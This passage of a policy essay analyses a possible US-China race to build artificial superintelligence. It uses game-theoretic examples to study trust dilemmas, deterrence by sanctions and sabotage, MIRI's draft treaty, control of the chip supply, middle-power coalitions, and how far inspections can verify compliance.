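Gan separates two reasons why the companies rush. Each wants the prize for arriving first, and each ignores the danger to others. To measure how much each reason matters, Gan removes them in both possible orders and averages the results. The contest for the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common limit when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, and for 44 per cent when that chance is 25 per cent. These figures describe a scenario, as Gan says, and they partly reflect its design, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose the racing speed the scenario had assumed. Still, they suggest that a government could do much to curb the race by making the prize smaller, even if it could not change how its rivals see the risk.

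### What each side believes about the danger

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and conclude that cooperation requires a shared assessment of the danger. Disagreement about the danger can be enough to start a race. Suppose the United States puts c at 3 and China puts it at 1, with the other numbers as before. China is then in a prisoner's dilemma and will race. The United States would prefer mutual restraint, but since China will race, the United States does better by racing too.

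The two governments can also race when they agree on c. Suppose both put c at 3, but each thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other puts it at 1. Each can then be at most 60 per cent confident that the other will hold back, but needs to be 67 per cent confident to hold back itself. Their agreement cannot prevent a race unless each convinces the other that it puts c at 3. International scientific assessments of AI risk are therefore useful in diplomacy, because two governments that publicly endorse the same estimate learn about each other's views as well as about AI.

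Governments may also disagree about whose system would be safer. Tan calculates the extra incentive this gives each of them to go first. In the LessWrong model, such a disagreement can also make agreement harder. With W = 1, D = 9 and L = −1, a state that puts the risk at 20 per cent for both sides needs to be 44 per cent confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If it puts its own risk at 20 per cent and its rival's at 40, it needs to be 62 per cent confident. The game is still a trust dilemma, since the state thinks its own system is no safer than before. But losing to a riskier rival now looks worse, so the state needs more assurance that the rival will hold back.

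Two governments may want different things from AI. Abraham and colleagues note evidence that the United States is more interested in developing the most advanced models and China in spreading AI through its economy. A reader of *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay in which Roussel's group explains its paper, thinks that the race to ASI is mostly an American idea and that China mainly wants cheap models and industrial robots.

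If so, second place would be worth more to China. If it is worth 8 instead of 2, and c is 1, China's gain from racing is only 0.5. China is then in a trust dilemma with a required confidence of 50 per cent, while the United States, with a gain of 2, is in a prisoner's dilemma. China would race only because the United States did, but an American official who saw China race could easily conclude that it had been determined to do so all along.

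### What the payoffs measure

The order of the payoffs determines which game two states are in, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim only that their tables get this order right. The required confidence also depends on how large the differences between payoffs are relative to one another. The thresholds in the three models likewise depend on the size of the catastrophe relative to the prize.

In utility theory, saying that extinction is nine times as bad as victory is good means that a government would be indifferent between leaving things as they are and taking a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of victory and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. On this reading, the threshold W / (W + D) is just the largest risk at which the government would build ASI if it had no rival, so it contains no information that the government did not already have. The formula is still useful because it replaces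 a vague argument about arms races with a question that a president could answer: if China had stopped for good, what risk of catastrophe would you accept to build ASI?

The same translation shows that the models' numbers are not interchangeable, because zero stands for the world without ASI in the LessWrong model and for a safe defeat in Roussel and colleagues' model with W at 1. At their lower limit, C = 1.6, a government would be indifferent between certain defeat and a gamble with a 62 per cent chance of victory and a 38 per cent chance of catastrophe. At their upper limit, C = 8.9, it would accept defeat to avoid a gamble with just over a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. Many people would choose to lose on those terms. It is less clear that a head of government would, since a leader might lose everything if a rival superpower won, and a 10 per cent risk might not feel real.

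Nobody has asked governments such questions under conditions in which they would answer honestly, so researchers have to infer the payoffs from behaviour. *The Selfish Moratorium* argues that the perceived cost of losing control has been rising among experts, officials and the public. It also takes the major powers' heavy investment and competitive rhetoric as a sign that they still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs. But two states between the limits of 1.6 and 8.9 would behave much the same way if neither trusted the other to stop.

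## The case that restraint must be backed by threats and rewards

Governments do not reveal their payoffs, so an agreement may have to hold even if some states would rather race. Under several proposals, states that want restraint would discourage others from racing through sanctions or sabotage, and reward restraint by sharing the benefits of AI.

Penalties can also help two states that both want to hold back. In the earlier example from the RAND model, to hold back, a government needed to be 67 per cent confident that its rival would too. It could be at most 60 per cent confident, because the rival might see less danger and race. A penalty with a 50 per cent chance of deterring such a rival would raise the government's confidence to 80 per cent, enough for it to hold back.

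### When a threat is enough

A group of states can deter dangerous AI research if five conditions hold. First, its members prefer joint restraint to a race. Second, they can detect a breach in time to respond. Third, they control something the offender needs, or can severely harm it in some other way. Fourth, they would be better off carrying out their threat than tolerating the breach, since otherwise the offender will expect them to back down. Fifth, enough of them do their share of the punishing.

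Suppose a state gains g if its breach succeeds and loses K if the group detects the breach and stops it, both measured against keeping to the agreement. If d is the chance of detection, the average result of a breach is

(1 − d) × g − d × K,

so a breach does not pay if

d > g / (g + K).

With g = 10 and K = 30, the chance of detection has to be above 10/40, or 25 per cent.

This assumes that a state loses the prize if the group catches it cheating. If the group can only impose sanctions, the offender keeps what it has built and gets g − K, the value of the prize minus the penalty. The probability of detection must then exceed g / K to deter cheating, and if the prize is worth more than the penalty, even certain detection is not enough.

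| Gain (g) | Penalty (K) | Detection needed if the group stops the project | Detection needed if the offender keeps the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 25% | 33% |
| 10 | 90 | 10% | 11% |
| 25 | 30 | 45% | 83% |
| 100 | 30 | 77% | No level is enough |

A government that expects ASI to bring a decisive military advantage is probably in the bottom row, because no loss of trade would outweigh that advantage. Sanctions might still deter it from starting a project it expected to take many years, but they would do little to stop one close to success.

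The offender also has to believe that the group will act. If it expects the group to notice 60 per cent of breaches but respond to only 30 per cent of those, it will put the chance of punishment at 18 per cent, and it can expect to gain from the breach in the top row.

A threat that all the members support can still fail if too many of them leave the punishing to others. Suppose ten states threaten to cut off supplies that a project needs. Each state's embargo adds 3 to the penalty and costs that state 2 in lost trade. If cheating brings a gain of 10 and has a 40 per cent chance of being detected, the penalty must exceed 15, so the threat works with six members and fails with five. Each state can reason that the other nine are enough, but if five states act on that reasoning, the threat fails.

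Deterring every developer is much harder than deterring one rival. If five developers are each 95 per cent likely to comply, and they decide independently, all five comply only 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). For all five to comply 95 per cent of the time, each would have to be 99 per cent likely to comply. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) counts about two dozen frontier laboratories in the United States and China, and presents this as few enough to govern. At 95 per cent each, two dozen laboratories would all comply only 29 per cent of the time. Common pressures could make their decisions less independent and raise these figures, but never above 95 per cent.

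This affects the law-abiding developers too, because each of the five can be only 81 per cent confident that the other four will all comply. In the earlier example of evenly matched rivals facing a 10 per cent risk of disaster, a state needed to be 82 per cent confident.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they estimate that the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

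### Sabotage by a single rival

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under MAIM, no state has to rely on others to punish a breach, because any state that fears a rival's project attacks it. In Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they argue that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone, and will therefore stop the rival by force, with cyberattacks on its data centres or even physical strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues think such projects are relatively easy to sabotage, so a state that expects this response should not make a bid for dominance.

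MAIM's threat is meant to deter a state from pulling ahead. If two states fear only domination, they may have no reason to attack each other while they advance side by side, even as the risk of losing control of AI grows. MAIM would prevent that kind of race only if the states also feared losing control of AI.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), describes MAIM as an analogue of nuclear mutually assured destruction in which states respond to a rival's bid for dominance with preventive sabotage. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, but a state using sabotage has to strike first, relying on its own estimate of how close the rival is to success.

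Whether a government would dare to sabotage a rival's project depends on how dangerous it thinks the project is. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance that the project will end in disaster, and expects sabotage to stop the project 60 per cent of the time. Sabotage would then cut the risk of disaster by 30 percentage points, so it makes sense only if it raises the risk of an equally disastrous war by less than that. If the government put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent, it should accept no more than a 6-point increase in the risk of war.

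Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is credible and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. The early nuclear age partly supports him, since the United States did not attack the Soviet bomb programme in the 1940s while it alone had nuclear weapons. But the early bomb threatened a rival's survival less than ASI might.

A supporter of MAIM could answer that covert cyberattacks carry much less risk of war than missiles. But they also do less damage. If the offender loses 5 from an attack instead of 30, a state with 10 to gain will hold back only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 67 per cent. The kinds of sabotage a government would be most willing to use against a nuclear power are therefore the least likely to deter it.

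*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a conclusion that is hard to reconcile with MAIM. In its basic model, the United States and China play a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium the two countries sabotage each other. Root then adds the "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might bring, repeated rounds, and possible pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes the competition less stable. The effect of repetition is surprising, since the prospect of future rounds often helps players cooperate. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

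The two accounts differ in what a state gets for holding back. Under MAIM it escapes sabotage. In Root's equilibrium, each side sabotages the other anyway. To see how much this matters, let d now be the chance that a state suffers sabotage if it races, and e the chance that it suffers sabotage even if it holds back. With a gain of 10 from racing and a loss of 30 from sabotage, racing is worth 10 − 40 × d on average and restraint is worth −30 × e. Restraint is better if

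d > 0.25 + 0.75 × e.

If a state that holds back is safe from sabotage, a 25 per cent chance of sabotage if it races is enough to deter it. If it still faces a 40 per cent chance when it holds back, the chance needed to deter racing rises to 55 per cent. If sabotage is certain either way, the threat of it cannot deter racing.

A policy of sabotage can therefore be stabilising only if states can tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones and leave the ordinary ones alone. That is difficult when the same data centres serve both kinds of project, and when states want to damage a competitor's industry anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could slow both countries and avert a race, but they warn that it risks military escalation and may not last once developers no longer need large data centres.

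Frelinger and Mueller propose riding out the arrival of AGI to limit the damage at whatever pace the technology develops. Because this relies on neither threats nor restraint, it avoids the problem of credibility, but it does not help against a system that escapes control and is too powerful for any defence.

### A treaty with penalties

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent ASI until developers can build it safely. Their November 2025 draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition that tries to include every country. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for r1, and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would require monitored facilities for any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together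 cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would also ban research that brings ASI closer or makes violations harder to detect.

If a member broke these rules, the coalition could demand closer monitoring, take away AI hardware or call for sanctions. The draft also allows "Protective Actions", from cyber operations to military attacks on AI hardware, against members and non-members. A state would normally have to try milder measures first, and it would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

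MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as a way to avoid war, because states that grasp the danger of ASI might otherwise attack on their own initiative. The procedure could reduce the fear of attack among states that comply (e in the formula above). Two governments are less likely to bomb a harmless data centre if they have agreed on what counts as a breach and have ways to settle doubtful cases.

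The penalties would work much better against a small country than against either of the two leaders. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, which acts only by consensus. Without American consent, the council could not order a surprise inspection of an American site, rule that the United States had broken the agreement or call for sanctions against it. China would have the same protection. Each would run its own verification, so China might well discover an American breach and could then take Protective Actions without the council's prior approval. In practice this would be MAIM again, and China would be relying on the United States to keep its promise not to retaliate just after it had broken other promises.

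Scher and colleagues probably could not have avoided this, because neither superpower is likely to sign a treaty that lets others authorise an attack on it. But the draft therefore gives the coalition a collective means of deterring everyone except the two states most able to build ASI. Between those two, the agreement has to depend on a shared preference for restraint, or on each country's own ability to punish the other.

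The draft does not oblige members to punish anyone. They must assist reasonable measures against a developer outside the coalition, or at least not impede them. The draft encourages but does not require them to help detect such a developer. MIRI notes that monitoring costs would burden small countries most and expects larger ones to pay for much of the monitoring early on. Concentrating enforcement in two countries means fewer members can wait for others to act, although the United States and China might each still hesitate to punish an ally.

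Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft agreement may also leave other states little time to respond if one withdraws. It lets existing chips remain in use so that people can keep the benefits of today's AI. A state that openly left might therefore be able to move quickly towards ASI. If the coalition instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The draft requires a departing state to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters, but a superpower that had decided to race could refuse.

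### What the nuclear record supports

MIRI's precedents come mostly from nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and Scher and colleagues write that people generally credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states down. But India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without ever signing it, and North Korea built them after leaving. MIRI's explanation of the draft says adherence should ideally be at least as high as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's. Yet the draft's commentary says that an ASI breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once", and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with four failures, falls well short of that standard.

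North Korea is one of MIRI's two examples of how the world can deal with a country that defies such a treaty. Most of the world imposed severe sanctions, but North Korea kept its bombs. Its leaders evidently thought that having them was worth the sanctions. The sanctions may have deterred other governments, but it is hard to know how many would otherwise have built a bomb.

Iran is the other example. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet cyberweapon to destroy many Iranian centrifuges in 2010. Sanctions helped bring about the 2015 agreement, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the United Nations lifted most of its sanctions. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined in nine days later. Fifteen years after the cyberattack, both countries still thought enough of the programme remained to bomb. With ASI, a delay that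 long could be very valuable if researchers used it to solve the safety problem, but sabotage is unlikely to delay a richer country for as long.

Iraq was also bombed in 1998 for obstructing weapons inspectors. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. These cases are therefore reasonable evidence that powerful states will punish weaker ones, but little evidence about whether anyone would attack an AI project in the United States or China. Scher and colleagues caution that precedents show that a measure is feasible, not that it will work.

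MIRI's *The Coalition* argues that rival states would join forces over ASI if they thought it as serious a threat as the Nazis. It cites cases in which enemies fought on the same side, including Iran and the United States in Iraq, and Churchill's alliance with the Soviet Union, whose ideology he detested. The wartime alliance is a less encouraging precedent than it looks, because the Soviet Union had a non-aggression pact with Germany and joined the Allies only after Germany invaded it in 1941. Governments waiting for equally clear proof that ASI is a threat might get it only after someone had built it. Each member of an AI coalition might also hope to win by building the ASI it had agreed to oppose, an option with no equivalent for Churchill in the war against the Nazis.

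### Control of the chip supply

The strongest reason to think a coalition could succeed is that advanced AI needs chips that very few companies can make. According to MIRI, American companies design the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of them in only a couple of plants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for etching them, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for the memory these chips need. MIRI thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies all belonged to the coalition, no outside country could realistically produce up-to-date AI hardware. An outsider's existing stock would also shrink as its chips wore out.

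This is good evidence about small countries. The leverage is weaker against China because China is trying to reproduce every step of the supply chain, though MIRI describes its progress as slow. Using that leverage against the United States would require Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands to cut off their most powerful partner.

Better algorithms would weaken control of hardware against everyone. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls to a third each year. The largest cluster that their draft would leave unmonitored, 16 H100s, would need about four years at half its maximum speed to carry out 10²⁴ operations, the amount at which the ban on training begins. After two years of progress at the estimated rate, it could train an equally capable model in a little over five months. The draft's ban on research is meant to prevent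 such progress, but it is the part of the draft that a coalition could least enforce by controlling hardware, since a new algorithm might come from a few researchers with ordinary computers.

Those who hold a critical supply may also be unwilling to withhold it. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg nevertheless sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The companies profited from sales that weakened the whole alliance's military position. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares CoCom with current American controls on China and concludes that the task is harder now.

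The American government has had trouble keeping to its own policy. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling advanced AI chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, as Bauerle Danzman (2026) describes in *A Strategy of Extraction*. By December it had also approved sales of the more capable H200. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China can exploit while claiming to want to win the AI race. Rhodium Group, in *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), sees a choice between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly, and expects a policy somewhere in between.

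None of these policies is quite a deterrent threat. A control that stays in place whatever China does slows Chinese research but gives China no reason to hold back, because restraint would not end it. A control that Washington lifts in exchange for a share of the revenue rewards payment rather than restraint. To use chips as a penalty for racing, the United States would have to supply them while China held back and cut them off if China raced. China could stockpile chips in the meantime, so the kind of access on offer matters a great deal.

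### Coalitions without the superpowers

Middle powers have a simpler interest in restraint than the United States or China. They are countries with considerable wealth or influence but little chance of winning the race. If a superpower builds ASI, they can only hope that it keeps control of the system and respects their sovereignty. In 2025, two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, proposed that such countries act together without waiting for the superpowers.

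Their agreement would take effect once its members represented 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of their AI services. If a country crossed agreed red lines in AI research, all the members would impose the corresponding penalty at once. The penalties would rise from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation, and in extreme cases members could claim a right to self-defence. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other, which would then have little choice but to join too.

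Fixing the penalties in advance is a sensible way to keep members from waiting for one another, and acting together spreads the target's retaliation among them. But Conjecture and ControlAI acknowledge that a superpower that believed ASI was within reach might tolerate even complete isolation for a chance of total victory. This is the bottom row of the earlier table, where sanctions cannot deter an offender that keeps what it builds. Their plan therefore depends on acting early, while the superpowers still see ASI as distant and its rewards as uncertain, which is also when middle powers have the least reason to make sacrifices.

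Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, praises the plan's honesty about what stopping a superpower would take but thinks no government would accept it. He objects that the plan offers members no way to back out gradually and rewards any member that defects. The United States could make those rewards larger by offering members lower tariffs, military protection or early access to its best AI. If a coalition has only just enough members to make its threat work, the threat could fail if even one of them accepts such an offer. The coalition could punish defectors heavily, but that would make governments more reluctant to join.

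Leicht concedes that countries with important positions in the chip supply chain have leverage, though he thinks using it would be economic suicide. The plan may therefore depend less on reaching 20 per cent of the world economy than on persuading two or three of these governments. Taiwan and South Korea are among the most important, but both rely on the United States for their defence, so they are also among the countries with the most to lose by trying to stop an American project.

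Middle powers may also prefer to use their influence for something other than restraint. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that they bargain for access to frontier AI, build factories and other physical infrastructure that complement it, and try to ensure that a future superintelligence would refuse to crush them. A government that expected this to work might no longer put joint restraint first, and a coalition against ASI would then lose that government's support before making any threat.

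### Rewards that a state can lose

The Non-Proliferation Treaty includes rewards as well as prohibitions. Its preamble affirms that all parties should have access to the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology. MIRI proposes a similar exchange for AI. Countries that join its proposed coalition could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer members would get technical help. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma does not require such rewards, but the rewards could bring in a state that would otherwise prefer to race.

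A reward deters a breach if the state would lose it when caught. In the first example, with a gain of 10 and a penalty of 30, a breach stopped being worthwhile at a 25 per cent chance of detection. If complying also brought benefits worth 10, which the coalition would withdraw if it detected a breach, the total loss would be 40 and a 20 per cent chance of detection would be enough.

Sharing the technology itself can have the opposite effect. If the same benefits came as chips and methods that would help a state build its own ASI, its gain from a breach might rise from 10 to 15. The necessary chance of detection would then be 15/55, or 27 per cent, slightly higher than with no reward. In the nuclear case, India made the plutonium for its first test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

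Access to AI that runs on the coalition's own machines is therefore a better reward than hardware a country can keep. But the recipient would depend on the coalition's computers, and a government that feared domination might see little difference between that and accepting second place. Goldstein and Salib's jointly run laboratory would meet that objection for the United States and China by giving both the best systems, but it would mean continuing to build them.

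Rewards can also go to the people who would do the work. In 1994 the new International Science and Technology Center began giving former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, so they would have less reason to sell their skills elsewhere. MIRI recommends funding jobs in safer research for AI developers whose work an agreement bans. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, so this would cost governments little compared with the industry they were closing down. The jobs would also make these developers more expensive for a country outside the agreement to recruit.

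### Trade as pressure for a deal

Salib and Simon Goldstein, writing in October 2026, expect China to reject permanent second place. They therefore argue that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both countries to pacing, which means slowing the development of AI. Their threat is meant to produce an agreement, whereas the penalties in MIRI's draft would mainly protect one that already existed.

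Suppose a pacing deal would be worth 3 to China, because it would stay behind, and a continued race would be worth 5, because it might still catch up. Verification cannot help, since China would refuse the deal even if it fully trusted the United States. A threat that lowered the value of racing from 5 to 2 would make the deal the better choice, as would a reward that raised the value of the deal from 3 to 6. The threat would do the United States little harm if it worked but a lot if China raced anyway, while the United States would have to provide the reward only if China accepted the deal.

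The threat encourages mutual restraint only if the United States slows down as well. If Washington restricted trade while its own companies kept racing, China would have to choose between racing under sanctions and falling further behind without them, and it might well choose to race. The offer would therefore have to include a binding limit on American development that Washington could not easily relax once China had complied.

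China can also apply pressure. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* reports that in autumn 2025 China was restricting rare earth exports, its regulators had again told companies not to buy Nvidia chips, and American farmers were losing billions of dollars in soybean sales. If Beijing expects Washington to give way first, a larger threat will not help, because carrying it out would also hurt the United States more. China Focus' essay adds that a decade of tariffs and export controls failed to discipline American companies operating in China because their commercial ties there were too entrenched. Companies with so much at stake would probably lobby against throttling too.

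The effect on trust is harder to measure. In July 2026, *Will Donald Trump's China squeeze for summit leverage actually work?* (Yang, 2026) reported analysts' warnings that new technology curbs and tariffs could sour President Trump's planned meeting with Xi Jinping. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to ASI, at least in public, but might feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. If China already prefers restraint, a threat could therefore persuade it that the United States is an aggressor, which is the harm Jervis warned of. But if China prefers to race, reassurance would fail without some pressure.

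A conditional offer is less risky than a threat alone when Washington does not know whether China wants restraint or a race. Washington could state in advance what limits it would accept on its own companies, which trade it would restore and how China could avoid permanent second place, and restrict trade only if China refused. China could then accept without being coerced if it wanted restraint. Choosing to race would at least mean giving up the trade, though China would still refuse the offer if it valued ASI highly enough.

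## How much each side must be able to see

A conditional offer to China would work only if each government could find out whether the other was complying. In a trust dilemma, verification has to make a state confident enough in its rival's restraint to hold back itself. Inspectors can fail by missing a breach or by reporting one that never happened.

### What an inspection can change

Suppose the United States starts out 60 per cent sure that China is holding back. If China is racing, inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of finding evidence of it. If China is holding back, they have a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, perhaps because a weather-forecasting project looks like AI training. The table shows how likely each combination of Chinese behaviour and inspection result is.

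| | Inspectors find nothing | Inspectors raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| China is holding back | 54% | 6% |
| China is racing | 8% | 32% |

If the inspectors find nothing, American confidence rises from 60 per cent to 54/62, or 87 per cent. If they raise an alarm, it falls to 6/38, or 16 per cent. The earlier example from the RAND model required 67 per cent confidence, so a clean inspection would be enough for the United States to hold back. Katzke and Futerman's example required 90 per cent, so a clean inspection would fall just short.

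A second clean inspection would raise American confidence to 97 per cent, but only if the two inspections were independent. If China had a site the inspectors did not know about, they would miss it the second time for the same reason as the first.

False alarms are a particular danger in a trust dilemma because they can start a race that neither side wants. If inspections raised false alarms 10 per cent of the time, a state that complied all year and was inspected every month would have a 72 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. At a 1 per cent rate, that chance would be 11 per cent. Governments would therefore need a way to settle doubtful cases. If a more thorough follow-up missed only 2 per cent of breaches and raised false alarms only 2 per cent of the time, American confidence would recover from 16 to 90 per cent when it found nothing. But the inspectors would need much closer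 access to Chinese facilities, and governments have often refused that kind of access.

### Why governments refuse inspectors

The world's armed forces cost $2.7 trillion in 2016, about 2.2 per cent of world output. Rivals could often keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons and share the savings, yet they seldom agree to do so. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, since a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect it. But inspections reveal more than compliance. An inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles, for example, also learns how to attack the base.

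In their model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. In each period, the first state can invest in weapons at a cost of k, and the investment succeeds with probability λ (lambda). If it fails, the monitors detect the attempt with probability τ (tau). Success gains the state G, measured against its position after punishment. But if the attempt succeeds or the monitors detect it, the state loses its reward for complying, which can be worth at most S, the total that the agreement saves both sides. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the state will comply if

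(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Suppose S is 20, k is 2, λ is 0.2 and G is 60. The right-hand side is 10, and the monitors must detect at least 37.5 per cent of attempts. If successful cheating were worth 100 instead of 60, they would have to detect 87.5 per cent. If G stayed at 60 but λ were 0.1, they would need to detect only 11 per cent. A technology that a state can develop quickly and that brings a large advantage therefore needs much closer monitoring.

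This sets a minimum for how much the monitors must see. Above some maximum, the monitoring state would learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

They also find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With good enough monitoring, the other side would see cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing. This may be too optimistic for AI, because a state that had closed its laboratories and let its researchers go could not respond as quickly as one that had never stopped. It would have to detect cheating earlier or keep the means to restart, which its rival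 would then want to monitor.

Iraq shows how the trade-off can lead to war. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies knew that Iraq was good at concealment, so when they concluded in 2002 that it was still pursuing such weapons, the lack of direct evidence did not surprise them. A clean inspection cannot reassure a government that expects inspectors to find nothing whether or not the other side is cheating.

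Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections for fear of revealing its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreements of the period limited battleships, which spies could count without the other side's permission. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. These cases were therefore important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the spending better inspections could have prevented, since the governments also had deep political quarrels.

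### Whether an ASI project would stand out

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that the severity of the trade-off depends on how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use it. The second matters because inspecting a widely used technology gives away more secrets. They assess 24 technologies on both features.

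| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970: several agreements | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear fuel: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and recent drones: no agreements |

They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. They expect AI to belong there too. Military and civilian AI systems may differ only in their code, and a government that let a rival read the code might expose many other weapons and products. They conclude that efforts to control military AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

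Vaynman and Volpe have weaker evidence for that conclusion than for their conclusions about weapons. They left out technologies that improve weapons but are not weapons themselves, such as electricity, and they describe AI as this kind of enabling technology. States never agreed to limit these technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe point out that states had little to gain from doing so. If ASI threatened the survival of both rivals, they would have far more reason to accept the risks of inspection.

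Katzke and Futerman accept that controls on AI in general would probably fail, but think ASI is different. A project to build it would need exceptionally large data centres, which satellites could see. It would also be separate from the rest of the economy, because nobody would be using ASI yet. States could protect most of their secrets by training frontier models and running military AI in different places. In a footnote, they concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or train ASI with much less computing power.

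Vaynman and Volpe's criteria for recognising military use are a good test of this claim. The first is physical appearance, and a large data centre is easy to see but looks the same from outside whether its chips are training a stronger model or answering customers' questions. The path of development does not help much either, since a company might build ASI by continuing its work on ordinary models. Deployment does not help much because a state could use a finished system in secret. The last criterion is how quickly an owner can convert the technology from one use to another, and a data centre's operators can move chips from serving customers to research by changing the software.

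Outsiders might see little change when a company paces its AI development. In an example from Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), pacing reduces the share of an imaginary company's computing spent on improving AI capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent, while 51 per cent goes to serving customers. The company could use the same chips in the same buildings either way.

An ASI project would therefore be hard to distinguish from ordinary frontier work, but that need not rule out an agreement. Nuclear fuel for a power station is also hard to distinguish from material for a bomb, and states accepted inspections anyway because these reveal little about their armed forces. Inspecting AI companies would be more sensitive because those that might build ASI also serve businesses and governments, and an inspector could come across customers' data or the methods that keep the companies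 ahead.

States can sometimes make different uses of a technology easier to tell apart. American and Soviet talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, partly because the Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as the Soviet missile force. By the early 1970s, missiles were in underground silos and space rockets took off from well-known sites, and the Americans stopped demanding inspections. Using separate data centres for AI research and for serving customers would help in the same way. But this separation would be easier to undo, because a data centre for customers could return to research without any building work.

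What an agreement bans also determines how much each side must see. A ban on producing nuclear material requires inspectors to visit a few large plants, whereas a ban on turning the material into weapons could require them to visit many military bases. For AI, a limit on the number of chips is easier to check than a limit on how they are used, but it would also restrict medical research and ordinary business. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) addresses a similar choice in rules for companies. The simplest reliable rule would treat everything an AI company does as capabilities work. The paper's definition leaves out some safety and product work, but deliberately errs on the side of counting harmless work as capabilities work. Some useful research is lost as a result, but this does not cause the kind of false alarm that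 starts a race, as long as both sides apply the same definition.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they can build, because others can often observe harmful actions without inspecting code. They acknowledge that states could respond only after the damage was done. That delay might be acceptable for many military uses of AI, but it would be too late to respond to an ASI that had already escaped control or given its owner a decisive advantage.

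### Knowing how far a rival has got

An inspector who confirms that a state is complying may also learn how advanced its AI is, which can make a race more dangerous. In the model from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), which Roussel and colleagues built on, the danger grows as competing teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own.

A two-team example shows why. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, both between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the higher score wins. The probability that the winner's system is safe equals the safety level the winner chose. Each team regards losing as being as bad as a disaster.

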